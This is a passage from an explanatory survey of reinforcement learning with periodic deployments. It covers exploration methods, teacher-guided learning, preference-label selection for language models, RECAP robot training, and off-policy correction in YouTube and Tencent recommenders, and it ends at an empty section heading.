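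A good starting policy doesn't necessarily help. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the passive policy is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the optimum, getting within $\varepsilon$ can take just as many episodes. This is consistent with the 30-step task, where the human operator's data sufficed because 4 per cent of the episodes contained the full solution. Another policy might get almost as much reward by a different route without its data ever including the better one. Xiao and colleagues add that promising results in offline learning nearly always come from datasets collected by a noisy, near-optimal policy, a setup they consider unrealistic.

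### Noise around the current policy

The simplest remedy is to deploy the current policy and perturb its actions at random. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to every action during a deployment and leave it out when they evaluate the policy. The log has to contain the perturbed action, since that action produced the outcome.

Adding noise to a policy's actions mostly explores close to what the policy already does. Suppose a policy has 10 actions and picks one uniformly at random 10 per cent of the time, otherwise taking its top-ranked action. Overall, it takes the top-ranked action 91 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent. The chance of it taking a particular sequence of five lower-ranked actions is one in ten billion, compared with one in 100,000 if every action were uniformly random. The base of the exponential in Xiao and colleagues' bound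 is 10 for uniformly random actions and 100 for this policy.

Acting entirely at random would make the news app useless, so the noise has to be small. Even then, 96 per cent of 30-step episodes would contain at least one random choice. This is harmless if a bad choice loses one click, but not if it makes a robot fall. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues don't compare their results with a version without noise, so we can't tell how much the noise helped.

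### A mixture spread over users

A service with many users can deploy several policies at once, assigning each user one at random at the start of an episode and keeping it until the end. If one policy in a mixture of 20 follows a run of five unusual actions, about 5 per cent of episodes will contain that run, and the share would be the same for a run of 25. The mixture therefore produces long, consistent departures from the usual behaviour that step-by-step noise almost never produces.

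Choosing the 20 policies is the difficult part. To predict which feature directions a candidate policy would cover, Huang and colleagues treat the product of two features, $\phi_i \phi_j$, as a reward and use stored data to estimate how much of it the policy would collect. Repeating this for every pair of features gives a matrix that describes the policy's coverage. Each selected policy gets an equal share of the episodes.

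The log holds complete episodes, and it should also record which policy each user drew so that engineers can compare the policies. A user who draws a bad policy keeps it for the whole episode. A platform can limit this risk by exploring on only a small share of its traffic, as YouTube does. A proof supports this design, but somebody still has to check 20 policies before release, even though they count as one deployment.

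### Noise where predictions fail

MUSBO, the successor to BREMEN, adjusts the noise to the situation. The robot runs its latest policy and adds two random terms to each action. One has a constant standard deviation of 0.01. The other has a standard deviation of

$$\zeta(s,a) = \max_i \lVert s' - \hat{s}^{(i)} \rVert_1,$$

which is the largest error that any of three neural networks makes in predicting the next state $s'$. In familiar states the errors are small and the robot acts almost exactly as trained. In unfamiliar ones it varies its actions much more. The log is the usual record of states, actions, rewards and next states.

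The formula needs the true next state before the robot has chosen its final action. A simulator can provide this by trying the intended action and rewinding. A real robot cannot rewind, so it would have to use the disagreement between the networks instead, as MUSBO already does for imagined steps.

Su and colleagues used the average cosine distance between states to measure how much each batch differed from all earlier ones on a simulated running task. In the second deployment, the distance was 0.995 for MUSBO and 0.972 for BREMEN. By the fifth, it had fallen to 0.941 for MUSBO and 0.858 for BREMEN, so MUSBO was still collecting more novel states. This variety improved the learned model more than it improved returns. When each deployment collected half as much data (25,000 steps), MUSBO's advantage on Hopper appeared only around the eighth and ninth deployments.

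The added risk is greatest where outcomes are least predictable, and MUSBO does not limit it. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. Prediction errors also stay high wherever outcomes are random, so on a real system the method could keep exploring situations after it has learned all it can from them.

### Different policies within safe limits

In each round, the industrial method of Najib and colleagues trains ten policies inside a learned model and runs each of them for 200 steps. One policy aims only for reward and safety. The training objective also rewards differences among the other nine, measured by the distance between the closest two trajectories:

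$$D = \frac{1}{H}\min_{k \neq k'} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert s_{k,t} - s_{k',t} \rVert.$$

Averaging the distances between all pairs of policies would be a poor measure of diversity, because one unusual policy could raise the average while the others stayed almost identical. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, also object to pairwise distances, which they say can produce redundant policies. They instead measure the volume that the whole population spans in a space of behaviours, which is zero if any two policies behave identically.

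Najib and colleagues tested two safety limits on a simulator of an industrial plant. One builds fixed bounds into the policy, so that quantities such as velocity stay between 30 and 70 on a scale of 100. This works only if engineers know the safe range and the actions have a known linear effect on those quantities. The other penalises actions that are unlikely under an estimate of the behaviour policy. As the batches become more varied, this estimate spreads out, which loosens the limit.

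The table shows the operating cost of the policy that ignores diversity, with standard errors. Lower is better.

| | Fixed bounds, no diversity | Fixed bounds, diversity | Likelihood limit, no diversity | Likelihood limit, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| Round 1 | 203.5 ± 2.6 | 204.3 ± 2.4 | 199.8 ± 3.4 | 198.7 ± 3.5 |
| Round 2 | 194.0 ± 4.5 | 190.6 ± 1.0 | 197.4 ± 3.8 | 197.0 ± 1.6 |
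| Round 3 | 189.2 ± 2.0 | 186.5 ± 1.5 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |
| Round 4 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 | – | – |

Under fixed bounds, diversity brings no benefit in round 1, as expected, because the varied data have not yet arrived. The later gains are modest, and the largest, 6.2 points in round 4, is only about 1.25 times its standard error. The drop in variation between runs is more consistent, appearing in six of the seven comparisons. But the table omits the cost of running the nine exploring policies, which a plant manager would want to know first because those policies control the plant for 90 per cent of each deployment.

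### Teachers

Someone who already knows the task can supply what the batch lacks. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues begin with a million recorded steps by a teacher, which the learner imitates. The learner then collects two million steps of its own, split into four or eight deployments. During retraining it asks the teacher what it would have done in the recorded states. The teacher doesn't act during a deployment, so this adds no risk for anyone the policy serves. (RECAP, a training method for robots, instead has people step in to correct the robot while it works.)

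A teacher may be wrong, so one version follows its advice selectively. It imitates the suggested action $a^*$ only if

$$Q(s, a^*) \ge Q(s, \pi(s)),$$

that is, if the learner's own value estimate for $a^*$ is at least as high as for the action it would have taken. Otherwise it trains on its own estimates. In another version, the teacher indicates the direction in which the learner should adjust its action.

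The experiments covered six simulated control tasks. Ordinary retraining after imitation made the policy much worse, because the learner's value estimates were still poor. A pull towards the imitated policy, strong at first and then fading, prevented this drop. Adding the teacher's actions improved results further and reached expert level within four deployments, but only if the teacher's influence faded slowly; performance fell sharply when it faded fast. The selective version started lower but also reached expert level, and it did not need this tuning. Advice on direction worked better than the pull alone but did not beat the suggested actions. With mediocre teachers, which scored about 600 compared with 900 for experts, learners surpassed the teacher in almost every experiment.

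All these teachers were trained agents that could answer any number of questions, but a person who spent ten seconds on each of two million recorded steps would need about 5,600 hours. The learner also finds out only what action the teacher would have taken, not what would have happened next, so a later deployment still has to test the advice.

### Which candidate to deploy

Offline training usually produces several candidate policies, because engineers try different algorithms and settings. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) studies how to divide a limited amount of real interaction among them. Testing every candidate thoroughly leaves little interaction for improving any of them, while committing to one early may use all of it on a policy that never improves.

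Only the best policy found by the end counts, so taking a risk early can be worthwhile. In one example, a safe option yields a policy worth 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. A risky option yields 3 or 2 with probability 0.1 each and otherwise 0. With three tries, the best plan starts with the risky option, because two tries remain to find a policy worth 1.

Their method fits a straight line to each candidate's latest test results and extrapolates it to a forecast $\tilde{v}_i$ with uncertainty $\tilde{s}_i$. If $v^*$ is the best result so far, the next candidate to train is the one with the smallest

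$$\frac{v^* - \tilde{v}_i}{\tilde{s}_i}.$$

Suppose the best result so far is 100. A candidate with a forecast of 90 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 2, while one with a forecast of 70 and an uncertainty of 20 scores 1.5. The method picks the second candidate, which has a lower forecast but a better chance of beating 100.

The experiments used 16 candidates and a million steps of interaction. Each turn used 4,000 steps to train one candidate and 1,000 to test it. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy obtainable with hindsight scores 100.

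| | Active choice | One random candidate | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 97.3 | 67.0 | 94.8 |
| Hopper | 87.2 | 53.0 | 33.8 |
| Ant | 53.6 | 40.2 | 22.2 |
| All tasks | 82.3 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| All tasks, 750,000 steps | 76.6 | 63.2 | 60.8 |

Picking the candidate that tested best after offline training, without further training, scored 28.6. Active choice helps little in the mazes, where an equal split is enough. It does poorly on Ant and on a swimming task, where candidates may show no progress for a long time and the budget runs out before the method can tell them apart.

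This approach reduces the amount of interaction but not the number of deployments. A million steps allow 200 turns, each of which trains a new version of some policy. Bozkurt and colleagues distinguish their problem from deployment complexity. With only five deployments, a team could not try all 16 candidates one at a time, but it could give each to a sixteenth of the users in a single deployment if all 16 passed the release checks.

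### Which responses people compare

A language model can write many responses to a prompt, and a developer can choose which two to show a rater. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the reward model's uncertainty to make this choice. The reward model has 100 additional small networks on top of a shared language model. Each combines a fixed random part with a trained part, so the networks tend to agree on comparisons that resemble the training data and disagree on others.

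For each prompt the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each small network $Z$ predicts the probability $p_Z$ that a rater prefers the first response of a pair to the second, and the algorithm asks about the pair with the largest variance:

$$\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_Z\big[\,p_Z(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big].$$

If all the networks predict 0.5, the variance is zero. The rater's choice is a coin toss, but the networks agree that it is, so they expect to learn nothing from it. If half predict 0.9 and half 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and the answer will show which half is wrong. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." (Other methods choose pairs by optimal design, the tool that Qiao and Wang use for exploration.)

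After every 64 prompts, the algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to a running average of its own recent versions. The training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it wins its comparison, minus one half, plus a small positive constant. Without this constant, performance eventually collapsed, as it had in earlier online methods.

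Asghari and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma model with nine billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method produced a model that beat the starting model as often as one trained by offline RLHF with 200,000. They also project that their method would match offline RLHF with a billion labels by using only a million, but this comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

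The labels came from a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, not from people. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner also assumed, and the same reward model was used to judge the final comparison. Human raters disagree with one another and change their minds, so the saving may be smaller with real people. The test also could not detect responses that the reward model rates highly but a person would not.

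The method needs fewer labels because it changes the language model much more often. The table shows the number of distinct models whose responses receive labels. The periodic method retrains from scratch after every 25,600 labels.

| | Labels | Models that wrote labelled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | 200,000 | 1 |
| Periodic RLHF | 200,000 | 8 |
| Information-directed choice | Under 20,000 | About 310 |

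In the notation of Matsushima and colleagues, the total $I \times B$ falls by a factor of ten while $I$ rises by a factor of about 300. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic retraining gives better results as the period gets shorter, so part of the gain comes from frequent updates rather than the choice of pairs. Whether this is a good trade depends on who provides the labels. If paid raters returned each batch within an hour, 310 updates would take about two weeks. If the labels came from customers, and each new model therefore had to pass a month of checks first, the same updates would take about 26 years.

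A developer can also choose informative pairs without changing the language model. The choice depends on the reward model's uncertainty, and the reward model can learn from each new label while the same language model keeps writing the responses. Asghari and colleagues report that Dwaracherla and colleagues tried this in 2024 and obtained significantly better reward models.

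## Robots that improve over rounds of deployment

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulators. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, instead had real robots fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes, and retrained the policy after each round. They trained their model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, with a method called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies).

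### The three steps of a round

The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and outputs arm movements. It first trains on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the target task. Training then continues in rounds, each with three steps.

1. The robots run the current policy, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
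2. A second network, the value function, trains on all the task's data so far. It learns to predict how many time steps remain until the robot succeeds, and treats a failure as a very long delay.
3. The policy trains on the same data, good and bad, with an extra line of text in its input: "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In the next deployment this line always reads "positive".

The label comes from two predictions one second apart. The robot takes 50 steps per second and each step costs 1, so the value $V$ is minus the number of steps remaining, and the advantage is

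$$A = -50 + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t).$$

If the predicted time remaining falls from 3,000 steps to 2,900 within that second, the advantage is $-50 - 2{,}900 + 3{,}000 = 50$, meaning the robot progressed 50 steps further than the value function predicted. If a fumble instead raises the prediction to 3,450, the advantage is −500. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the researchers usually set so that about 40 per cent of the new autonomous data qualify.

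The value function can also trace a failure to its cause. Physical Intelligence's announcement of $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled coffee basket, into an espresso machine because it had grasped the portafilter at the wrong angle. A good value function drops at the grasp, so the grasp gets the negative label.

Both networks restart each round from their pre-trained versions instead of the last round's, which the researchers found useful for avoiding drift. Even so, the behaviour that the new policy imitates shifts from round to round, because the data include attempts by every earlier policy.

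### Why the extra input improves the policy

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and let $I$ mean that an action's advantage exceeds the threshold. A network that imitates only the actions labelled positive learns, by Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(a \mid s, I) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(I \mid s,a)}{P(I \mid s)}.$$

The numerator $P(I \mid s,a)$ is 1 for actions above the threshold and 0 for the rest. If a share $p$ of the recorded actions in a state is above the threshold, the new policy makes those actions $1/p$ times as likely and drops the others.

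Suppose that a robot holding a half-folded shirt has three options. The times assume that it afterwards behaves as it did in the data.

| Next action | Share in the data | Seconds remaining | Advantage in seconds | Policy with threshold 0 | Policy with threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.2 | 40 | +22 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Flatten again | 0.5 | 60 | +2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Shake out | 0.3 | 80 | −18 | 0 | 0 |
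| Average seconds remaining | 62 | | | 54 | 40 |

By definition, the recorded behaviour has an average advantage of zero in every state. Removing actions whose advantage is below a threshold cannot lower that average. The total gain in return is the sum of these averages over the states that the new policy visits. None of them is negative, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

The policy also stays near the data. An action that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ never takes keeps a probability of zero, as it does under a KL penalty. The KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is exactly $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of actions that are positive in a state. When 40 per cent are positive, the divergence is 0.92 and no action becomes more than 2.5 times as likely. With 10 per cent, the threshold used for folding T-shirts and shorts, the divergence is 2.3 and the limit is 10 times.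 The threshold therefore limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as the penalty does in behaviour regularisation.

The argument assumes correct advantages, but RECAP has to estimate them. *SimPT* (2026) identifies a weakness in using the value function to label the same attempts it was trained on. If it has memorised how long each successful attempt took, its prediction falls by exactly 50 steps every second, and the formula gives every action an advantage of zero. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, had this problem when a large value function memorised its training episodes. They switched to a smaller one and trained it for one pass through the data.

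### Results by round

Amin and colleagues measure success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. A robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and takes three minutes per attempt has a throughput of 16. At 90 per cent and two minutes, its throughput would be 27. The table compares each result with that of the policy trained on demonstrations alone, unless otherwise noted.

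| Task | Time limit | Rounds | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 2 | 300 autonomous attempts per round | Success above 90% after round 1; throughput up 50% after round 2 |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 2 | 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers per round | Success up in both rounds; throughput down in round 1, then doubled in round 2 |
| Espresso | 200 s | 1 | 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
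| Varied laundry | 500 s | Not stated | 450 autonomous attempts and 287 with takeovers in total | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |

The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory.

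In box assembly, the policy from the first round succeeded more often than its predecessor but completed fewer boxes per hour. It would have passed a pre-release test based on success rate but failed one based on throughput. Yet its deployment provided half of the new data for the second round, which doubled throughput.

Two rounds are few for a task that can last 30,000 steps (ten minutes at 50 steps per second). They can be enough because, as with the human operator in the 30-step task, the starting policy already succeeds some of the time. RECAP explores in a simple way, through randomness in the policy and human takeovers, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable only when the initial policy already acts sensibly.

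### What takeovers and autonomous attempts contribute

A takeover can stop the robot before a mistake does damage, and it provides data on what an expert does in a situation that the policy created. Demonstrations rarely cover such situations, because an expert seldom makes the robot's mistakes. Unlike the teachers in the earlier simulations, the expert also controls the real robot, so the data include what happened after the expert acted.

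RECAP labels every human correction as positive, even though experts are not always right and an interruption can disrupt the task. People also have to notice a mistake in time, and they cannot easily correct a movement that is only slightly slow. Amin and colleagues used no takeovers for T-shirts and shorts because the policy was already approaching the expert's speed. The 50 per cent rise in throughput therefore came from autonomous attempts alone. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) add that removing autonomous data made the policy worse on this task, and that the relative value of corrections and autonomous data varies between tasks. For boxes, espresso and varied laundry, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from each.

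It is also unclear which source of data fixed one fault. The researchers laid a T-shirt out so that the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time. According to the main text of the 2025 paper, this improvement came from autonomous data alone, but an appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for this experiment.

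*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) uses RECAP over three rounds and turns each attempt interrupted by a human takeover into two records with the same beginning. One continues with the human's correction and ends in success, while the other continues with the robot's own movements and counts as a failure from the moment the person stepped in. The value function can then compare both continuations from the same situation.

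*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the largest test of autonomous data, with up to 96 robots on tasks such as folding clothes and packing phones. Training on demonstrations alone gave a mean success rate of 36.3 per cent. Adding training with takeovers raised it to 81.0 per cent, and further training on autonomous attempts raised it to 97.3 per cent. In the last stage, the policy imitated only successful attempts, with priority given to moments that resembled those leading up to recent failures. Takeovers brought the larger gain, but they were introduced first, when the policy had more failures to correct.

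The fleet received updated policies throughout training rather than in a few deployments. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, success was highest, at 86.7 per cent, when policies were updated every 500 training steps. It was 80.0 per cent with updates every 1,500 steps and 75.0 per cent with updates every 100. More frequent updates were therefore not always better, possibly because each policy collected too little data before it was replaced.

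### Imitating successes or estimating values

Filtered imitation is simpler than RECAP. It trains the policy to copy only the successful attempts, so it discards everything in a failed one. If a robot grasps a roll of tape perfectly and then misses the hook, the policy does not learn from the good grasp.

*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* compared three approaches on six simulated tasks, starting from policies that succeeded 30 to 65 per cent of the time. Plain imitation did worst, since it copied failures too. Filtered imitation improved at first but often levelled off early. Using value estimates to choose among proposed actions gave significantly better results, and this approach also clearly benefited from larger batches on all but one task. Adding a small amount of slowly varying noise, which pushes several successive actions in the same direction, helped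 further.

The same study ran three rounds of 30 attempts on a real robot that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook, starting from only five demonstrations. The value-based method raised the success rate by 30 per cent, while filtered imitation brought no improvement. A third method trained the value function on all 90 attempts but kept proposing actions from the original policy. It did worst, so the policy itself also had to learn from the new data.

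Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates all actions but gives much more weight to good ones, did worse than choosing among proposals. It did not improve the policy on any of the six simulated tasks. Amin and colleagues also tried it on the data used for their final T-shirt policy, and it produced a much slower robot than RECAP did.

Outside tests of RECAP have been less encouraging, although *RePO-VLA* (2026) used a reproduction because the official code was unavailable. In the fleet study, one round of a reimplemented RECAP scored 11.5 percentage points below the fleet's own method on average. On phone packaging, its score fell from 79.2 to 75.0 per cent.

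Kripner and Straka tested a similar method on a simulated arm that moves a chess king between two named squares. They added 1,000 of the policy's own attempts to 1,000 demonstrations, and 10,000 to 10,000 in a second experiment. Neither RECAP-style labels nor filtered imitation clearly beat training on the demonstrations alone. The label did affect behaviour, as the policy succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts when it was positive and 24 per cent when it was negative. With 1,000 test attempts per policy, a gain as large as Physical Intelligence's would have been hard to miss. But their version left out the pre-training with labels, tested corrections separately with an automatic coach instead of humans, and measured success rather than speed. RECAP's gains may depend on those missing parts, or on longer tasks where there is more time to save.

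Physical Intelligence has since moved towards one model for many tasks. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that performs as well as specialists fine-tuned for each task. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, these specialists include the $\pi^*_{0.6}$ policies for laundry, espresso and boxes. The training method for π0.7 can also keep failed or slow attempts in the training data by describing their quality and speed in the model's input.

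### Retraining a world model from each round's data

Real attempts are slow, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore use each batch to improve a world model, which predicts the video that would follow from a robot's actions. As in BREMEN, the policy then practises inside the learned model. In each of two rounds, the robot makes 50 real attempts at each of five kinds of task, including scooping snacks and drawing a circle. The researchers retrain the world model on all the real attempts so far and generate 500 imagined attempts per task. Another network classifies each imagined attempt as a success or failure, and the policy imitates the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

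Failures in the real data were essential. Guo and colleagues took 50 recorded interactions, 20 of which had failed in reality, and replayed them inside the world model. A model trained on expert demonstrations predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data cut this to one, but the number of real successes wrongly predicted as failures rose from two to four out of 30.

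| Mean success rate | Before deployment | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation, real attempts only | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| VLAW, real and imagined attempts | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

One round with imagined attempts achieved almost as much as two rounds without them. The final difference of 11.6 points is more than three times its standard error, given 250 test attempts per policy. Filtered imitation kept improving here, unlike in the tape task, perhaps because each round provided 250 real attempts across the five tasks instead of 30.

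### Why robots are a favourable case

In all these loops, people can see whether the robot succeeded, for example whether a box is assembled and in its place when the time runs out. The policy can therefore train on actual outcomes instead of predictions of what people would prefer. Someone still has to define success, as the T-shirt collar shows, and automatic judges make mistakes. When Guo and colleagues simply asked their judging network whether an attempt had succeeded, it classified 8 of 18 failures as successes. They greatly reduced such errors by accepting only attempts that the network rated at least 80 per cent likely to have succeeded.

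A person can also stop the arm while it is making a mistake, but this is harder with a large fleet. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, adding robots to the takeover stage eventually stopped helping on two tasks and hurt on a third, possibly because the operators could not watch every robot. Even in the autonomous stage, people monitored safety, labelled outcomes and reset the scene.

Most failures affect only one robot and whatever is within its reach. During the 96-robot run, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working and faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time. But a flaw in the shared policy could affect every robot that runs it. Researchers can look for such flaws on a few robots first, as they did in the fleet study by testing each policy on two robots that had supplied no training data.

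## Scheduled updates on recommendation platforms and in a clinical trial

Wang and colleagues observe that many recommenders based on reinforcement learning come close to growing-batch learning, since engineers usually can't update a live policy after every click. The policy stays fixed until the next release, and on a video platform it may choose videos for hundreds of millions of people. Nobody can watch every recommendation, whereas a person can stop a robot arm in the middle of a mistake. Phone-based health programmes also update on a schedule, but they have far fewer users and stricter rules about what may change.

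### Learning from other recommenders' logs

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that YouTube put into production. The policy picks candidates from millions of videos, and a separate ranking model scores them along with candidates from other recommenders before anyone sees them. A recommendation the user doesn't click has a reward of zero. Other rewards reflect what the user does, and the return is the sum of rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

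The policy learns with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. REINFORCE assumes that the current policy produced the data. At YouTube, engineers collect logs every few hours and training changes the policy many times before a new version goes live, so the data come from older versions. The logs also include data from other recommenders that work quite differently.

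Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of ten videos, where video 1 has a reward of 1, video 2 a reward of 2, and so on. The old policy shows worse videos more often, from 18 per cent of the time for the worst to 2 per cent for the best. Without a correction, the new policy ends up showing each video in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. That product is $10 \times 1$ for the best video and $1 \times 10$ for the worst, so the new policy shows both equally often, about 4.5 per cent of the time each.

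The remedy is an importance weight, as in the tests of a candidate policy on old data. If $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the mixture of old policies would show video $a$, each logged event changes the new policy by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\; R_t\; \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the return and the last factor is the direction that makes the video more likely. With this weight, the simulated policy learns to show only the best video. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all later actions and adjust for how often each policy reaches a given state. Chen and colleagues leave these out, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates much less noisy.

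They also have to estimate $\beta$, because they don't control many of the other recommenders, and some of these always make the same choice in the same situation. A second output of the policy network learns to predict which video the old mixture would show. If one recommender always shows video A and another always shows video B, the estimate reflects how often each video appears in the logs.

### Whole pages and capped weights

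YouTube shows a page of videos, but the correction above teaches the policy to find the single best one. Chen and colleagues therefore optimise the chance that a video appears anywhere among $K$ independent draws from the policy, which is $1-(1-\pi)^K$. This multiplies each update by

$$K\,(1-\pi(a \mid s))^{K-1}.$$

With $K = 16$, a good video that the policy draws once in a thousand times gets a multiplier of about 15.8, so its probability rises quickly. Once the policy draws it 20 per cent of the time, the multiplier has fallen to 0.6. The video then has a 97 per cent chance of being on the page, so there is little reason to raise its probability further, and other good videos can gain probability. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video per page and that a video's return doesn't depend on its neighbours. Neither assumption is quite true, but without similar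 assumptions the number of possible pages is far too large to handle.

As in the tests on old data, a few huge importance weights could dominate the result, so the production system caps the ratio at $e^3$, or about 20.

Chen and colleagues argue that trust regions, which limit policy change in robotics, don't suit recommendation. The catalogue and users' habits change so fast that the policy has to change substantially too, and feedback arrives slowly compared with the number of videos. They also tried reducing noise with a KL penalty, but it brought no gain beyond capping. The cap limits how much one record can influence training, while still letting the policy change substantially if many records support the change.

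### Live tests and a slice of random traffic

YouTube's recommendation system returns several of the most probable videos and fills the remaining places by sampling from other high-scoring candidates, since completely random recommendations would include some inappropriate videos. In a first test, this randomised policy made no measurable difference to viewing time.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues examined whether the data gathered through exploration were useful. They split users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 per cent. The first two groups got a policy without randomness, trained on their combined data. The last group got a randomised policy, trained on data from the 90 per cent group and from itself. Both models had the same amount of training data, but only the second model's data included exploration. Viewing time was 0.07 per cent higher in the last group, or about 2.5 seconds per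 hour. The gain was small, but exploratory traffic made up only about a twentieth of that model's training data.

| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory data in training | No exploratory data | +0.07% | – |
| Importance weights | Randomised policy without weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, $K=16$ | Importance weights alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |
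| Cap raised from about 20 to 148 | Top-K system | −0.52% | – |

The importance weights changed what people saw, nearly tripling the share of candidates from outside the most frequently recommended videos. Raising the cap probably hurt because the policy learned too much from a few logged videos that happened to do well.

We can't add up the gains in the table because each improvement became part of the system that supplied data for the next test. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing later experiments with earlier systems. In most of the tests, few users saw the new policy, so nearly all the logs came from the control policy. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a new policy learns from another policy's data than of what it would achieve over many rounds of collecting its own.

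### Mixed exploration on a short-video platform

*Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy with a smaller decision to make, used at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Other models predict how a user will react to each video, for example whether they will like it or watch to the end. The policy, BatchRL-MTF, chooses 12 weights that combine such predictions into one ranking score. It can choose different weights for each user and moment, and the platform retrains it every day on the past three days of data.

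Training uses BCQ, the offline method by Fujimoto and colleagues that keeps actions close to those in the data. The policy therefore depends on which weights the platform has already tried, so the platform gives two groups of users exploratory weights. One group gets weights drawn at random, and the other gets the current policy's weights plus a little noise. The training set includes equal numbers of sessions from both groups, which covers unusual weights without limiting exploration to bad ones.

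Before any live test, a separate estimator predicts each candidate policy's return from held-out logs and penalises actions outside the data. This screen is practical but lacks the formal guarantee of safe policy improvement. TD3, a learning method with no safeguard against unfamiliar actions, scored so badly that Zhang and colleagues never showed its policy to users. They compared the other methods with a single set of weights for all users in a month-long live test.

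| Method | Offline estimate | Time in app | Positive interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchRL-MTF, mixed exploration | 4.1 | +2.22% | +9.12% |
| BatchRL-MTF, random exploration only | 3.0 | +0.86% | −1.28% |
| CQL, which lowers the value of unfamiliar actions | 5.2 | +2.32% | +10.26% |
| UWAC, which gives uncertain actions less weight | −297 | −0.51% | +16.06% |
| TD3 | −648 | Not tested | Not tested |

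Adding noise around the current policy clearly helped. The offline estimates also ranked the four methods tested live in the correct order for time in the app. CQL did slightly better than BatchRL-MTF on both live measures, but Zhang and colleagues preferred their own method because its outputs were more stable. UWAC scored poorly in the offline estimates and reduced time in the app, but it raised the rate of likes, shares and other positive interactions more than any other method.

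### Optimising a listening session

Chen and colleagues' correction includes only the current action's ratio. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) also includes the ratios for some of the recommendations that follow. In this work on music recommendation, a session is a run of consecutive recommended tracks. Multiplying several ratios better reflects what would happen under the new policy, but the product varies more, so they limit how many ratios to keep.

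Their network processes a whole session at once, which makes these products easy to compute during training. On Yambda-5B, a public dataset of music listening, keeping several ratios gave a higher estimated return than keeping one. The policy also beat models trained to predict the next track or the next one the user would like.

Matveev and colleagues made these estimates from logs, without a live test. They trained a model of users' reactions and corrected its predictions with reweighted records from real sessions. This "doubly robust" method is unbiased if either the old policy's probabilities or the predicted returns are exactly right, but the researchers had to estimate both. They also let the recommender simulate users' later reactions before choosing a track. More simulation raised the predicted return, but that prediction also relied on a model of users.

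### What viewing time leaves out

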